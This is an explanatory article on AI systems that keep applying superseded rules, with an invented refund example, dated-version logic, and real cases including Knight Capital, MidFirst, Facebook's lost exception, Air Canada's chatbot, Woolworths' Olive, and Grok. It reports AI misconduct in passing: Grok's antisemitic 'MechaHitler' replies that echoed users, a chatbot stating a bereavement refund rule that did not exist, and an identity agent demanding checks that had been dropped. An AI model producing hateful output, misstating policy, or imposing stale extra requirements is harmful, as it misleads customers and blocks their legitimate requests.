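# Policy version drift in deployed AI systems: how to detect a system still operating under an outdated rule set

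## What it means for a system to run on an outdated policy

Policy version drift occurs when a deployed AI system keeps applying an earlier version of its rules after the organisation running it has put a newer version in force. For instance, a retailer might shorten its refund window while its customer-service system keeps paying refunds under the longer one. This can happen without any malfunction, since the system may be following the old rules exactly as written.

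A policy is the set of rules that fixes what a deployed system may, must or must not do. (In reinforcement learning, the same word means a mapping from observations to actions.) The policy in force is the version that the organisation treats as binding for a given decision at a given time. The runtime policy is the version that the running system applies. Drift exists whenever the runtime policy is an earlier version than the policy in force. Every decision the system makes in that state is a stale decision, even if the new version would have led to the same outcome. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) similarly require that whatever depends on policy in a financial AI system use the version that is "currently approved and effective". They count a superseded rule as a control failure even when its only effect is too much checking.

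A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. Its operator usually gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation. Longer documents, such as a refund manual, are often kept in a searchable collection called a retrieval store. When a request arrives, software fetches the relevant passages from the store and passes them to the model. An agent is a system of this kind that also plans, uses external tools and takes consequential steps with little or no human intervention.

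An agent acts through tool calls, and two identical calls can run under different rules. The model writes the name of a tool, such as "issue refund", and its arguments, such as the order and the amount, and the host software around the model carries out the call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a study of one widely used standard for such calls, points out that the host separately selects the program, configuration and replica that will execute the request, and that the ordinary call contains no record of that choice.

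A system's rules are rarely all in one text. *PolicyBank* (2026), which studies agents that refine their understanding of their rules, defines an agent's specified policy as whatever its policy documents, system prompts and business rules together permit. Any of these can become outdated while the others are updated. Version numbers don't reliably show which text a machine holds, since somebody can edit a file and forget to change the number. Engineers therefore also compute a digest, a short string derived from a file's content that changes whenever the content changes.

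### The refund agent, an invented example

Suppose a hypothetical retailer runs a refund agent on 20 instances, or parallel copies of the same software. Together they handle 10,000 requests a day, 500 each. Version 6 of the refund policy allows refunds for 60 days after purchase. Version 7, which takes effect on 1 March, allows them for 30 days. Nineteen instances receive version 7 on time, and one never does.

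On most requests, the stale instance is indistinguishable from the others. Both policy versions pay a customer who asks 12 days after purchase and refuse one who asks after 70. They differ only on requests made 31 to 60 days after purchase, which make up 2% of traffic. These are the discriminating cases, the inputs on which the old and new versions require different outcomes. The stale instance receives about ten of them a day.

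*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a formal counterpart to that 2%. It measures the drift between two consecutive versions of a system by the probability that they treat the same request differently. For versions 6 and 7 of the refund policy that is

$$D = P\big(o_6(x) \neq o_7(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a request picked at random from the traffic, and $o_6(x)$ and $o_7(x)$ are the types of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate, authorise an action) that the system chooses for it under each version. If versions 6 and 7 differ in nothing but the window, and a request can end only in payment or refusal, $D$ is 0.02. A value above zero is no fault in itself, because the retailer changed the rule in order to change some outcomes. The statistic also has a blind spot that *RADE* acknowledges: it misses a change of content within the same type of outcome. When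 the stale instance refuses the 70-day request and explains that refunds end after 60 days, the refusal is right and the explanation is out of date.

### Too lenient or too strict

In the refund example, the stale instance approves refunds it should refuse because the new version is stricter. If the retailer had instead lengthened the window from 30 days to 60, the same failure to deliver the update would have caused wrongful refusals. The direction of the error depends on how the two versions differ, not on why the old one is still running. If a revision tightens one clause and loosens another, the same stale instance will make both kinds of error.

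An outdated policy can be stricter than the current one. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) simulates agents that screen customers for compliance risk. Under the first version of the rule, they must flag a case when the type of name match is in scope and an ownership stake reaches 25%. In one variant, the threshold rises on a set date to 30, 40 or 50%. An agent still using the first version would keep flagging a 27% stake that the new rule clears. The identity-check system that Guda and colleagues ran for a consumer-credit product made the same kind of error in live use when it demanded extra verification that the lender had dropped.

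Excess strictness causes problems, though it is easy to mistake for caution. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off for agent rules in general: a policy that is too permissive fails to catch violations, and one that is too restrictive blocks legitimate work. A monitor that checks only for forbidden actions can catch the generous refund agent but will miss the over-strict screener, which never does anything forbidden. Complaints are more likely to reveal excess strictness, because customers who were wrongly refused may complain if they know the rule has changed, while those who get money they were not owed seldom do.

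### Four dates

"The policy changed on 1 March" can refer to any of four events. The adoption and approval dates below are also invented for the refund example.

| Date | What happens | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The people with authority over the rule decide to change it | 3 February |
| Approval for production | A reviewer clears the new version for use by the live system | 20 February |
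| Effect | The new version becomes binding for decisions | 1 March |
| Activation | A given running instance starts to apply it | 1 March on nineteen instances, never on the twentieth |

The date a policy is adopted and the date it takes effect are the easiest pair to separate, because legislation routinely sets them apart. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. Its duties on high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, were originally due to apply from August 2026. Guda and colleagues record that an amendment in 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, so a recorded effective date can itself become outdated. The test material for *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), a system that checks agents' proposed actions against versioned rules, records both when a legal source was available and when its provisions apply, so that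 nobody scores a future duty as already enforceable.

A policy must also specify which event its effective date applies to, such as the purchase or the refund request. In the refund example, version 7 governs every request made on or after 1 March, whatever the date of purchase. If the retailer had instead let earlier purchases keep the old window, version 6 would have stayed in force for those customers well into spring, and the twentieth instance could not have made a wrong payment before 1 April, when a purchase made on 1 March turned 31 days old.

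An instance's activation lag is the time between a policy taking effect and the instance activating it. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, policy changes "take effect across all agents immediately", which assumes a lag of zero. That may be a fair simplification in a design paper. In the refund example, the assumption holds for nineteen instances but fails for one, which never activates the new version. An instance can also activate a version too early. If it activates version 7 on 26 February, it refuses refunds the retailer still owes. This is premature activation rather than drift, but comparing the effective and activation dates detects both.

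Approval is the hardest of the four to place. Suppose the reviewer is late and doesn't clear version 7 until 5 March, so all 20 instances apply version 6 for the first four days of the month. If the retailer treats the effective date as authoritative, every decision in those four days is stale. If it holds that no rule binds the live system before sign-off, version 6 stays in force until 5 March, and the same software with the same outputs is a case of late review rather than drift.

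Guda and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in their own procedure for selecting a policy, which keeps the approved documents, narrows them to those whose effective period includes the present, and takes the highest remaining version. In the case of the late reviewer, it would discard version 7 at the first step and, if nobody had entered an expiry date for version 6, return that version without an error. They still class such a case as a breach of their rule on current policy, because the compliance staff had already retired the old provision. They propose giving the effective dates set by compliance staff priority over approval, and sending affected cases to a person until the newly delivered version is signed off. That seems the better default where the organisation has publicly announced a date, because it stops the wait for review from silently extending the old rule without requiring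 anyone to load an unreviewed file.

Whichever act the organisation chooses, it has to judge each decision by the version in force when it was made. A refund paid on 27 February, 45 days after purchase, remains correct. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system uses the policy version and the time of evaluation as inputs to the decision alongside the request, and checks old requests against the old rules.

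### Faults that resemble drift

An observer who sees a refund paid in mid-March, 40 days after purchase, can tell that something went wrong but not what. The cause may be drift, or the agent may have received version 7 and broken it, perhaps because the model miscounted the days or gave in to a persistent customer. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still misapply it to a particular person. Delivering version 7 again would not correct that kind of error, nor would it help if version 7 were badly drafted. *PolicyBank* uses the term "policy gap" for a written policy that disagrees with what the organisation requires in at least one situation. If the drafters meant to exempt faulty goods but forgot to write the exemption down, 20 instances all running version 7 will refuse customers who should get refunds.

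Policy version drift differs from concept drift, a term from statistics and machine learning for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts. For example, a fraud detector loses accuracy when fraudsters alter their methods. Nobody announces such a change, so engineers have to estimate from data when it happened and what changed. In policy version drift, the organisation wrote the new rule itself and knows its date. The incoming requests may also stay the same. Customers may ask for refunds on 2 March just as they did on 27 February, so a monitor that checks only for shifts in the input data would detect nothing.

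A silent change of model is hard to distinguish from policy drift by behaviour alone. Many organisations rent their language model from a provider, and when the provider replaces it, the same system prompt and documents can yield different decisions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) observes that the provider's release is "not an institutional change event", so ordinary change control does not register it. Under the framework, the agent is suspended until it passes validation again. Checks on the rule files will not reveal the change either. *KYA* (2026), a proposed trust layer for autonomous systems, detects changes to an agent's definition by computing a digest over the fields that carry policy. According to its documentation, this method misses a new model from the provider, a tool that returns different data and a changed retrieval collection. The last of these matters for drift because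 the collection may contain policy rules, such as one for refunds.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: an invented rule or an old one?

A language model can also produce a rule that never existed in any version of the policy. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages,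 interest and fees.

*Moffatt* might be a case of policy version drift. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary from the law firm McMillan, observes that it may have been a simple program with prepared replies, in which case the error could have come from an "inaccurate or outdated script". *AI Gone Wild*, a note on the case from the law firm Manatt, says the chatbot fabricated the policy, but the tribunal did not find that it had.

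Some evidence suggests that Air Canada once had a similar rule. An undated CTV News guide reports that the airline gave bereavement refunds after travel if the customer applied within 90 days. JB0591 (2017), in *Bereavement Fare*, a post on the travellers' forum FlyerTalk, thanks the airline for applying its bereavement policy "post travel". But the refunds in the CTV News guide covered only international flights, and Moffatt flew between Vancouver and Toronto. The guide also counted the 90 days from the death, while the chatbot counted them from the date of the ticket. The chatbot may have followed an old script, reproduced an old rule inaccurately, or produced a rule that never existed. Finding out which would require the chatbot's source text and the airline's dated earlier policies. The tribunal could decide the case without either, because it held Air Canada responsible for all the information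 on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

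## Cases in which superseded rules stayed in use

It is unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot was following an outdated rule. In six other cases, the system's owner or an outside body has traced a fault to outdated rules, code, text or checks. Only three involve a language model. The other three involve ordinary automation or human reviewers, but the evidence for them is stronger because regulators or an appeals body investigated.

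### Updates that arrived late

The closest match to policy version drift in an AI system is the identity-check agent that Guda and colleagues ran for a consumer-credit product. Lenders must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as Know Your Customer. This lender had previously used fixed rules and human reviewers, who handled about 100 applications a day and typically took two or three days over each. The agent coordinated four sub-agents, which verified identity documents, fetched credit-bureau data, checked whether a policy on bank transfers applied, and decided whether the applicant needed an additional identity check, called "step-up" verification. With the agent, about four in five applications went through on the same day.

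The lender's compliance team dropped the step-up verification requirement for applicants above a certain credit score, and an automated feed delivered the revised document. But a person had to sign off on each document before it could enter the live agent's retrieval store, and nobody had yet signed off on this one. The agent kept retrieving the old document and requiring the extra check for applicants who no longer needed it.

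The lender's internal auditors found the problem, which the agent's own monitoring had missed. A check against the latest approved version would have passed throughout. The auditors classed the episode as a control gap. The known consequences were inconvenience to applicants and a possible breach of American rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Guda and colleagues mention no fine.

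The account has serious limits. Guda and colleagues are describing their own deployment, and the audit records are confidential to the lender. The code they published is not the production system, and the test data are synthetic, so neither can confirm what happened. They don't say how long the delay lasted, how many applicants it affected or what evidence led the auditors to the old document. They do report that the system's tool-call logs could not at first be linked to individual applications. If this was still true during the delay, the lender may have had no reliable way to count the people affected.

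The account of the sign-off step is also inconsistent. Most passages describe it as the cause of the failure, but one describes it as part of the remedy that followed. Perhaps the sign-off came first and the lender added version checks afterwards. If the sign-off came later, something else must have held back the new document.

In 2020, MidFirst Bank missed two additions to the list of people and organisations whose assets American banks must block. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps the list, published a finding on the case that gives the dates and amounts (OFAC, 2022). The rule against serving anyone on the list had not changed, but the additions changed which customers it covered.

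OFAC added two MidFirst Bank customers to its sanctions list at 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020. Between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon, the bank processed five transactions for them, totaling $604,000. Over the next two weeks it processed another 29, totaling $9,879.02.

MidFirst Bank paid a vendor to screen its customers and believed that the vendor compared all of them with OFAC's sanctions list every day. The vendor ran its daily comparison only on new customers and those whose details, such as a name or address, had changed. It screened the whole customer base once a month. MidFirst's own screening was also monthly. On 5 October, the vendor's monthly report identified two customers whom OFAC had listed 14 days earlier, and the bank promptly blocked their accounts.

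The vendor was already checking new customers against the list every day, so its copy of the list was probably up to date. But the bank relied on existing customers' last clearances, which were out of date, until the next monthly run. That run could have been up to 30 days away.

OFAC issued a formal finding of violation instead of a fine, partly because 98% of the money had moved within hours of the listing and $400,000 of it had only moved between one customer's own accounts. Daily overnight screening would have stopped most or all of the 29 later transactions, but not the $604,000 that had gone through by early evening. In November 2020 MidFirst began rescreening every customer by hand whenever the list changed, instead of waiting for a scheduled date.

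### Updates that missed a copy

The most expensive of the six cases, at the American broker Knight Capital, involved no AI. Knight's trading made up roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, which ran on eight servers, took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled each one by sending smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

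In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where it could still run. Power Peg relied on a running count of shares traded to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the router's sequence without retesting Power Peg, which left the function without a working stop condition.

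In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

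On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges, in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

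When the market opened, senior employees at Knight noticed large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order, but they did not yet know the cause. The account had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Evidence of the cause had been available since about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half earlier, when an internal system began emailing a group of employees. It sent 97 emails, each citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally didn't read them when they arrived.

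While the old code, Power Peg, was still trading, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Returning to the previous version is a standard response to a bad release. Here it made things worse because those servers also still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there.

Power Peg had sat unused for nine years before it ran for those 45 minutes. Unlike the stale refund agent, which applies version 6 exactly as the retailer wrote it, Power Peg no longer worked as it had in 2003, because Knight had changed the software around it. Someone who knew only how it used to work would have underestimated the damage it could cause.

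Knight had received a smaller warning ten months earlier. After a disaster-recovery test one weekend in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes when trading began on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but the SEC found that it still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

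At Facebook, human moderators worked from outdated instructions. The company banned content that supported people or organisations it had designated as dangerous. In 2017 it wrote an internal exception that let users discuss such people's prison conditions, partly because of international concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party who is imprisoned in Turkey. Facebook failed to transfer the exception when it moved to a new review system in 2018. The text remained in a training annex, where moderators were unlikely to find it during a normal review, so in effect they went back to the stricter rule that applied before 2017.

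The omission lasted about three years. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged people to discuss his isolation in prison. An automatic system flagged the post, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator upheld the removal. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. Facebook found the lost exception while preparing its explanation for the Board. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, the error might never have been discovered without that appeal.

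Facebook restored the post on 23 April 2021, but by 29 June it still hadn't put the exception back in its moderators' guidance. Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago* later reported the correction. Nobody knows how many other posts moderators wrongly removed. Facebook told the Board that working this out was "not technically feasible", and it didn't collect error rates for individual exceptions.

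Facebook had never published the exception, and the Oversight Board argued that this secrecy had let the mistake go unnoticed for so long. A user whose post was removed could call the decision unfair but could not cite the rule that permitted the post.

People made the decisions in this case, but Facebook also used classifiers, programs that learn from past decisions to sort new content. The Board advised the company to check whether removals made without the 2017 exception had entered the classifiers' training data and to take them out where necessary. It did not establish that any had. If some had, restoring the written guidance would have corrected the moderators' decisions, but the classifiers would still have been trained on the old rule.

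### Retired text in two chatbots

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that replies to users' posts on the social network X, published antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that xAI, Grok's developer, blamed the chatbot's instructions and not the underlying language model. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, which remained live for 16 hours.

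The company said it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and then ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which matter. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines these tests identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". These lines would explain why Grok echoed extremist users.

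xAI's tests are good evidence that those lines affected the output, if the company ran and reported them properly. They cannot show that the lines were old or that an update had brought them back. For that, the public has only the company's word.

Another possible explanation for the posts is a rule that was current at the time. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July, adding an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that rule contributed to the posts, removing the old lines would not have fully fixed the problem. On 9 July, Elon Musk gave a different explanation, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

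xAI suspended Grok's replies and apologised. Engadget adds that the company removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and began publishing the new system prompt. The cost was reputational as far as the published accounts go, since none of them puts a figure on it.

In a much milder case in early 2026, Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, startled some customers by talking about its "mother". A company spokesperson's comments to the *Australian Financial Review* suggest that the remarks came from scripts dating back several years. According to The Conversation, an old decision tree probably answered with a matching "fun fact" when a customer typed something that looked like a birthdate. Woolworths removed the script after customers commented on it.

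Olive runs on a large language model, but the outdated script was ordinary automation, so testing only the model would not have found it. It is also doubtful that this was policy version drift, because Woolworths is not known to have retired the script or adopted a rule against such replies before the complaints. If it had done neither, the script was old but not superseded. Olive also had trouble with the prices of basic items. The Conversation treats this as a separate problem, which can arise when a language model has no reliable connection to a live price database.

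### How the failures came to light

| Case | What made the decisions | What was out of date | How long | How it was discovered | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-credit identity checks | Language-model agent | Policy document in the retrieval store | Not published | Internal audit | Unneeded checks on applicants; possible breach of consumer-protection rules |
| MidFirst, 2020 | Ordinary automation, run mainly by a vendor | Existing customers' last clearance | 14 days | The vendor's monthly screening | 34 prohibited transactions; no fine |
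| Knight Capital, 2012 | Ordinary automation | Code on one of eight servers | 45 minutes in use, after nine years unused | Staff saw unexpected positions | Over $460 million in losses; $12 million settlement |
| Facebook, 2018–2021 | Human moderators, after an automatic flag | Moderators' guidance | About three years | A user's appeal | Unknown number of wrongful removals |
| Grok, 2025 | Language model | Instructions, by xAI's account | 16 hours | xAI noticed offensive replies | Extremist posts, suspended replies, public apology |
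| Olive, 2026 | Language model with scripted replies | Scripts | Scripts several years old; time in error unknown | Customer feedback | Embarrassment |

A routine automated check found the problem only at MidFirst, and the problem had arisen because that check ran only once a month. At Knight, xAI and Woolworths, people noticed strange results and traced them to the cause. Facebook discovered its lost exception because it had to justify a single decision to an outside body. The lender's auditors may have compared the document in use with the one in force, but Guda and colleagues don't describe the auditors' method. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that anyone else made that comparison before the harm occurred.

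In four of the cases, the correct version already existed and was available to the organisation. The lender's feed had delivered the new document, seven of Knight's servers had the new code, Facebook's exception was in a training annex, and OFAC's list was public. The people responsible for the rule had done their part, but the correct version did not reach the point of decision. Grok and Olive fit this pattern less well, because their problems came from old material that nobody had fully removed. Knight had both problems. If its staff had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the server they missed nine years later would still have lacked the new code, but it could not have run Power Peg.

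The failures with obvious effects ended soonest. Runaway trading and antisemitic posts drew attention within hours, while moderators removed permitted posts for years. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but this one is plausible because a wrongful removal looks like any other until somebody checks it against the current rule.

The harm was also easier to measure in some cases than in others. Banks and brokers record each transaction, so OFAC could list MidFirst's prohibited payments to the cent and the SEC could count Knight's trades. Facebook had records of removals too, but it couldn't tell which ones the missing exception would have prevented.

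The six published cases are not enough to estimate how often superseded rules stay in use. They became public because a regulator acted, a user persisted, customers talked or practitioners chose to publish. An organisation that quietly corrects an outdated rule has little reason to announce it, and one that hasn't noticed the rule can't report it. If one such failure in ten becomes public, six cases imply about 60 in all; if one in a thousand does, they imply about 6,000. The cases give no way of choosing between those figures. There is also no count of the policy updates that went through properly, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The cases probably overstate the share of failures that end quickly, because they leave out superseded rules that are still running unnoticed.

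## Where a system keeps its rules and how each copy falls behind

A policy copy is any place from which a deployed AI system takes its rules. Some copies are executable, such as program code and machine-readable rule files. Others are text that a language model reads, such as a system prompt, a retrieved document, the agent's stored notes or earlier messages in a conversation. A model may also have learned rules in training, and editing these copies doesn't remove those rules. An update reaches each copy by a different route, and each route can fail at a different point.

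### Code, configuration and feature flags

The simplest copy of a policy is a number in program code. If the refund agent's payment function rejects purchases older than 60 days, a programmer has to change that number for version 7, and somebody has to install the new program on all 20 instances. Knight Capital's technician missed one of eight servers during installation. A missed server is easy to detect by comparing program digests, because its digest differs from the others.

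Teams often move such numbers into configuration, which they can change without a new release. A running program picks up the change only if it reads the setting again. Kubernetes is a system that runs many copies of a program across a group of machines, and its tutorial *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap* shows both outcomes. In one exercise, the programs reread a file every ten seconds. The operator changes the file's content from "football" to "cricket", and the logs soon show the new word. In another, the programs receive the setting as an environment variable when they start. The operator changes "apples" to "mangoes", but the logs keep showing "apples" until the operator replaces the running programs.

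If nobody replaces the running programs after the central setting is edited, they keep the old value, while programs that start later for another reason, such as a rise in traffic, get the new one. The central setting looks right throughout. A start time earlier than the edit suggests that a program is stale.

A feature flag is a named setting that a program obtains from a central service while it runs. Software from LaunchDarkly, which sells such a service, keeps flag values in a memory cache that by default never expires. LaunchDarkly says that during an outage, programs that are already connected continue with the last values they received, while newly started ones use a fallback value that a programmer wrote into the code. If the flag for the refund window is set to 30 days but its fallback is still 60, a program that starts during an outage would apply the 60-day window.

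LaunchDarkly advises customers to review the fallback whenever they change how a flag is used, and to prefer a more restrictive fallback where compliance is at stake. A more restrictive fallback protects against unauthorised payments, but customers still need to review it because an outdated fallback can also be too strict.

### Policy bundles

Some organisations write their rules in a form that a separate program can evaluate, and package them in a file called a policy bundle. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program of this kind, downloads bundles from a server and answers other programs' queries about what the rules allow. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes the delivery as "eventually consistent", meaning that all instances should reach the latest version, but not at the same moment. In the example configuration, an instance waits 10 to 20 seconds between checks for a new bundle,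 so the normal activation lag is short.

An instance can also check a new bundle's digital signature and the digest of every file in it. If any check fails, the instance keeps the old bundle and reports an activation failure. An instance that can't reach the server at startup can load the last bundle it saved to disk, if its operators enabled saving. This is sensible, since running without rules could be worse than running with old ones. But if the retailer signed version 7 with the wrong key, all 20 instances would stay on version 6.

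Bundles leave a better record than most copies because each can carry a revision identifier, and the status report records failed activations. But the identifier is optional, and the reports help only if somebody reads them, which nobody at Knight did with the emails about Power Peg.

### System prompts and instruction files

Many applications fetch their system prompt from a central store and keep a local copy to save time. Langfuse's *Caching of Prompts in Client SDKs* describes a local copy that counts as fresh for 60 seconds by default. After that, the next request still gets the old prompt immediately, while the software fetches the current one in the background. Langfuse's *I'm not seeing the latest version of my prompt. Why?* explains that an application therefore has to request the prompt twice after the 60 seconds are up to receive an update.

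This would do little harm in the refund example. Each instance handles 500 requests a day, or about one every three minutes. If the requests were evenly spaced, each instance would handle one request under version 6 after the retailer published version 7, for a total of 20 stale decisions. Since the two versions differ on only 2% of requests, the chance that any of the 20 would have the wrong outcome is about one in three. But on an instance that customers rarely use, the single stale decision could come days after the change.

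The more serious risk is the fallback prompt that a programmer can store in the code for use when the local cache is empty and Langfuse is unreachable. It can be many versions old, and the application will run on it without an error. Unless the application logs the version or digest of the prompt it used, there is no direct record of which prompt was behind a decision.

Coding agents, which write and edit software, often take their standing rules from a file in the project, commonly named AGENTS.md. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) examines six weeks of daily use of such rules in a personal repository, a version-controlled collection of files for job applications, language study and administration. Three agent tools worked in the repository, and each loaded AGENTS.md at the start of a session, so a session opened before an edit could keep using the old text.

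The repository also existed on both a laptop and a server. To stop agents on the laptop from editing out-of-date copies, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that synchronised the two every few minutes. This caused file conflicts in the middle of sessions, so a further change paused the timer whenever an agent was active. The pause protects work in progress but delays updates to a machine while it is in use.

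### Documents in a retrieval store

Before a model can read a revised document, someone has to approve it, and software has to divide it into passages and add them to a searchable index. The old passages then have to be removed from the index. The consumer-credit lender's document stopped at the approval step. If the process had stopped at the removal step instead, the index would have held both versions.

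*ContextNest* (2026), a paper on a system for controlling which documents agents can use, warns that an index of all stored files and their version history may return superseded versions alongside current ones. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from software documentation, in which a question about one release of the programming platform Node.js retrieves passages about three releases, which differ on whether a function is stable, experimental or deprecated.

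Search by meaning doesn't reliably distinguish a current rule from an outdated one. Retrieval software commonly converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) considers a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit is almost equally similar to both versions because it doesn't contain the number.

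Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, uses a simplified model of embeddings that makes the reason clear. Let $k$ be the direction for a rule's subject, such as "refund window", and $v_n$ the direction for the value in version $n$, such as "60 days". The embedding of version $n$ is then $k + g v_n$, scaled to length one, where $g$ sets how much the value affects it. A question about the current window points along $k$ alone. If $k$ and $v_n$ have length one and are at right angles, the similarity is

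$$\frac{k \cdot (k + g v_n)}{\lVert k + g v_n \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

The result doesn't depend on the version number $n$, so every version scores the same. In real text, small differences in wording break the tie, regardless of which version is current.

A separate notice that changes a rule may be even harder to find. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a search to check whether a security flaw in a software library has been fixed. In a collection of 2,300 documents, the report of the flaw ranks high, but the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th because it uses different words. Similarly, when a customer asks about refunds, a system could miss a memo that reads "section 4.2 no longer applies."

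### Stored agent memory

Some agents write notes for later use, such as a customer's address or a rule they looked up. A new note doesn't necessarily replace the old one. Murshed measured what happens when both remain, using 892 facts from the public database Wikidata. Each fact, such as an athlete's team, had changed between 2010 and 2020. Murshed stored each version as a short sentence, in date order, and then asked for the current value. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 facts and reported results on the other 468.

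Ordinary embedding search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, and an older method based on matching words did so for 59.2%. Since 423 of the 468 facts had only two versions, choosing one at random would have done about as well.

To fix this, the software can either use dates to put the newest version first or overwrite the old version when a new one arrives. Murshed also gave the top five search results to two language models, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4.6, and checked their answers. The overwriting method in this table treats two sentences as versions of one fact if the subject's full name matches.

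| Method | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5 correct, no dates shown | GLM-4.6 correct, no dates shown | Qwen2.5 correct, dates shown | GLM-4.6 correct, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Search, newest first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwriting | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Putting the newest version first doubled the share of correct first results but made Qwen2.5's answers worse. The old version was still among the five results, and without dates the model had no reliable way to choose between them. Showing the date beside each entry raised both models above 94%, regardless of the search method.

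Dates take little effort to add, but they have to be right. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, the newest-first method's score fell from 92.5% to 48.4%. The method also did much worse on facts with three or more versions, scoring 53.3%, because as tuned it compared only the top two results, and the current version was often not among them. This is a problem for policies that change every quarter, since they soon have that many versions.

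A policy also has more than one date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), which tests how outdated documents affect models' answers, finds that reliable dates consistently reduce errors but warns that knowing when a document was written is not enough. If the refund agent ranked policies by approval date, it would start applying version 7 on 20 February instead of 1 March.

Overwriting depends on recognising that two entries concern the same thing. When later sentences used a short form of the name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", exact name matching fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. A method that treats sufficiently similar sentences as the same fact, which Murshed says is common in memory products, fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Overwriting also depends on versions arriving in order. When the final version arrived before its predecessor for a quarter of the facts, exact matching dropped to 72.9%.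 An organisation could cause the same error by re-importing an old manual after a new one.

Overwriting also erases the old text, which an auditor may need to judge past decisions. Murshed advises against it where the history is itself the record. Marking old entries as invalid was as accurate as overwriting them when the matching was good, but it increased the number of stored entries from 467 to 995.

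Products advertised as handling updates may not apply them. In a smaller test on 150 facts, the memory system Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated entries as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. That search ranked the current version first for 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% when Murshed changed it to use them. An older release of another system, Mem0, updated existing memories as new ones arrived, but a newer release only added entries.

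These tests show that storing the new version isn't enough to make an agent use it. The percentages don't estimate how often a refund agent would retrieve an old rule, because every fact that Murshed queried had changed, the basic search kept every version, and the sentences were much simpler than a policy manual.

### The history of a conversation or workflow

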